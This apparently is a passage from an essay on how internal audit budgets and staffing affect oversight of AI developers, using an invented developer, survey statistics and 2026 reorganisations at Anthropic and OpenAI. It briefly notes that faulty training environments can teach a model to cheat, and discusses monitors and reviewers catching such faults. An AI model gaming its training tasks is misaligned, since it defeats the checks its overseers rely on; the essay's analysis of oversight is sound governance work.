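An executive who controls the audit budget can avoid an audit of her own area without arguing against it. With 12 auditors, the invented developer has 57 days more than its annual plan requires, but with 11 it is 80 days short, which is exactly the time one moderate-risk audit takes. The executive could cut one post, say it was to save money, and then suggest that her area can wait.

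The head of audit may soften a harsh report if she knows it could lead to her team losing two posts next year. The board would then have no cut to detect, and no request to soften the report, because neither would be needed.

According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, a budget too small for an audit team's responsibilities may impair the team's independence. The head of audit must confirm the team's independence to the board at least once a year and report any incident that may have impaired it. The head of audit should therefore include a severe budget cut in that report, as well as raising it in the budget discussion.

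In many companies the chief financial officer has considerable influence over the audit team. The Internal Audit Foundation found that heads of audit at publicly traded and privately held organisations mostly report to the chief financial officer on administrative matters, although they usually answer to the board or its audit committee for audit work. The Institute prefers that they report to the chief executive on administrative matters. At an AI developer, that still leaves a conflict of interest, because the chief executive may be the most eager to release the next model.

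Managers still have a legitimate part in the decision, because they know what other teams need and what specialists cost, while most directors work part-time. The board can hear managers' objections and keep the final say by reviewing the head of audit's original request alongside management's proposed amount. It can also require board approval for any cut during the year, and meet the head of audit without executives present.

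### Budget cuts and the appeal of alignment

In the Internal Audit Foundation's 2026 *Pulse* survey, 19% of heads of audit reported budget cuts in 2025 and 18% reported smaller teams, up from 11% the year before. The share losing staff was just below the 19% recorded in 2009, during the financial crisis, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. Of all respondents, 45% considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient and 25% moderately sufficient.

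In the same survey, 59% of heads of audit who said their team was fully or almost fully aligned with the organisation's strategy called their funding sufficient, compared with 29% of those who said it was somewhat aligned. These groups had roughly 217 and 136 members, so the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. According to the Internal Audit Foundation, the pattern held regardless of sector, industry or team size. The Journal of Accountancy presents alignment as a potential key to getting the organisation's support.

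The survey doesn't show that alignment leads to more funding. The effect could run the other way, since a team that barely finishes its compulsory audits has no time to examine a new strategy. The same people also rated both their alignment and their funding, so a head of audit who feels positive about her job could rate both higher.

A gap about as large as the real one could appear even if becoming more aligned wouldn't improve anybody's funding. As an invented example, suppose 100 heads of audit get on well with their executives and 100 don't. Of those who do, 90 call their team aligned, and 70% of both the aligned and the unaligned call their funding sufficient. Of those who don't, 30 call their team aligned, and 20% of both groups call their funding sufficient. Overall, 69 of the 120 aligned heads of audit (58%) call their funding sufficient, compared with 21 of the other 80 (26%).

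The economy may also explain much of what happened to budgets. CFO Brew's *Internal auditors had a rough 2025* says it probably caused the changes and points to cuts in government funding for nonprofits, health care and education. The survey's sector figures fit this explanation. Educational services had the second-highest share of closely aligned audit teams, at 63%, yet 31% of its teams had their budgets cut. Manufacturing had the lowest share of aligned teams, at 47%, but only 21% had cuts. A team can have its budget cut and still have enough funding, so these figures don't disprove a link between alignment and sufficient funding, but they suggest that alignment does little to protect budgets when the whole organisation is short of money. Following the same teams for several years would show whether better alignment tends to come before or after better funding.

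A head of audit who aligns her plan with the organisation's strategy in the hope of more money could weaken her independence. Some alignment is compulsory, because Standard 9.4 requires the audit plan to support the organisation's objectives and take account of its strategies and risks. If an AI developer's strategy is to release a new model every month, for example, the auditors should test whether the safety checks can keep up. But the head of audit could instead drop that test because its findings might delay a release, and use the time to look for savings on computing costs. Executives might describe either plan as aligned with the strategy, so the board can ask which audits the executives didn't want. If the answer is "none" every year, the head of audit may be choosing her audits to please them.

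### Signs that the team is too small

Any budget is a forecast, so the board needs evidence of whether the approved team can handle its work. Under the standards, the board should review the team's progress through the audit plan, and the Institute suggests comparing planned with actual hours. Both checks are useful, but they can miss a shortage, because a team can finish on time if its plan was too small. The measures below are more likely to reveal one. Their thresholds are invented and would need adjusting after the first year.

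| Measure | How it can mislead | What triggers a review at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk units overdue for audit | The number falls if managers get a unit rated as moderate risk, or if nobody lists a new unit | Two units unaudited for over 12 months, or one for over 18 |
| Findings still open | Managers may be slow to fix faults, or the auditors may be finding more of them | A serious finding 90 days past its deadline, or ten repairs that have waited over 30 days for an auditor to check them |
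| Repeat findings | Managers may have ignored good advice, while a low number may mean that no auditor went back | The same serious fault twice in one unit, or in three different units |
| Audits cut short | Auditors may have had enough evidence to stop early, or managers may have refused them access | A high-risk audit that skips a planned test for lack of time |
| Releases that outran their checks | Managers may have waived or narrowed a check, or staff may have used the model internally before its release | One major release or internal rollout before a required check is complete |

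The board needs to look at the numbers of overdue and shortened audits together, because a team can reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose high-risk audits take 150 days instead of 100. Eight auditors could complete seven of the ten in a year and leave three overdue, or they could spend about 110 days on each, finish all ten and report none overdue. In the second case, the board would see the shortage only if it also asked which tests the auditors had skipped.

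The number of open findings depends on how many faults the auditors report and how long each takes to close. If they report 60 a year and the average finding stays open for six months, about 30 will be open at any time. If a larger team reports 120 a year and each takes just as long to close, about 60 will be open, although the company is no less safe. How long findings have been open is therefore a better warning sign than how many there are. Hiring auditors helps with repairs that are waiting for an auditor to check them, but not with repairs that managers haven't started.

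Repeat findings are informative only as a share of the units auditors have revisited. Two repeats in four revisits suggest that repairs often fail, while two in 20 are much less worrying.

#### When releases outrun the checks

Developers are under growing pressure on this last measure. In a memo reported by WIRED in July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that demands on safety were still increasing as the company trained models much faster and release cycles became much shorter.

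Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks in simulated environments, and a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments it used in production for roughly a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them during the freeze and rebuilt its review process.

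A pause reduces a backlog but doesn't necessarily fix its cause. If monitors flag 50 environments a week and reviewers can judge 40, 260 are waiting after 26 weeks. A four-week freeze with no new flags reduces the backlog to 100, but if the same rates then resume, it returns to 260 within 16 weeks. A developer therefore has to increase its reviewing capacity or produce fewer doubtful environments. Anthropic tried to do the latter by setting stricter specifications.

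A shrinking backlog can also be a bad sign. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Auditors can check for this by re-examining a random sample of dismissed warnings. If hurried reviewers are making most of the mistakes, the second line is short of staff, and hiring more internal auditors would document the shortage better but wouldn't fix it.

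#### What a review should decide

A trigger should start an investigation rather than automatic hiring, because the cause might be a missing skill, a manager who withholds access or an unrealistic plan instead of too few auditors. The head of audit shouldn't investigate alone, since she has an interest in a larger team and may want to hide her planning mistakes. The audit committee could ask an outside reviewer to examine the audits that set off the trigger.

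The standards already require an independent assessment of the audit team, but only once every five years. A developer with a major release about every 110 days could release 16 models between assessments. The Institute of Internal Auditors says boards may want assessments more often, for example after heavy staff turnover, and should receive the complete results directly from the assessor. Two companies that assess each other don't count as independent, but three or more companies that assess each other in rotation may. Frontier developers could use such a rotation to find assessors who understand the work, if they could agree on how to protect confidential information.

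### Staffing under pressure in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reorganised safety or security staff in 2026. Neither change was mainly about internal audit, but both illustrate how hard it is to tell from a staffing change whether a team is adequate.

#### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, about three months before the company discovered the test incidents, although Anthropic described it in a 31 August post about its response to them. According to Anthropic, its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also switched from training models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

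The size of the move suggests that Anthropic considered its earlier staffing too small for the risks it faced. It also shows that a developer can find people quickly if it is willing to delay products. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria measure adequacy better than headcount does because they depend on results. But in its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone independent of the teams confirmed that the criteria had been met.

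Even with this many people, the work left a serious gap. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the July disclosures revealed the fault. The engineers were strengthening defences, which is first-line work. Looking for areas the programme didn't cover would have been a normal part of an internal auditor's job, though an auditor might have missed the gap too.

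A move like this can also increase the need for auditors. If 150 engineers rebuilt the controls in four of the invented developer's high-risk units, the auditors' earlier findings about those units would no longer be reliable. Auditing the units again would take 400 working days, or about three auditors for a year. A company that strengthens its first line in an emergency should therefore also budget for auditing the new controls.

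#### OpenAI's Preparedness team

The facts are less clear at OpenAI, whose Preparedness team assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

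Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its earlier article and apologised. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added OpenAI's denial but noted on 18 August that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. It also said nobody disputed that subjects such as biology and cybersecurity had been assigned to separate senior staff. So the disagreement seems to be partly about whether these staff still form one team.

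Neither account gives the number of people who assessed catastrophic risks before and after the change, or how much time they had for it. The Next Web reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If so, total staffing may have stayed the same even if the Financial Times was right. The team could also be too small even if OpenAI was right that it still exists.

The more important question is who can stop a release. The Next Web argues that one named team can take responsibility for saying that a model has crossed a critical threshold, and that outsiders can hold that team to account afterwards. It also gives the opposing argument that people can file warnings with a central team without acting on them, while specialists working alongside engineers can influence the product earlier. Both arguments are plausible, but specialists who answer to a product's managers have less freedom to delay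 it, so their work provides weaker independent evidence.

OpenAI also lost experienced people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Joshua Achiam, who had led work on mission alignment. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, left in July. Four departures barely change a large company's headcount, but they can remove much of the judgement needed to recognise a weak safety test, and a board that receives only the number of filled posts wouldn't notice that loss.

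After a reorganisation like this, a head of audit should update her assurance map even if no posts have been lost. At the invented developer, relying on the evaluators' attacks on the safety classifier saves the auditors 60 days of work a year. If the evaluators started reporting to the executive who builds the classifier, the auditors could no longer treat those attacks as independent evidence. The head of audit would have to put the 60 days back into her plan and tell the board which other audit this work would displace.
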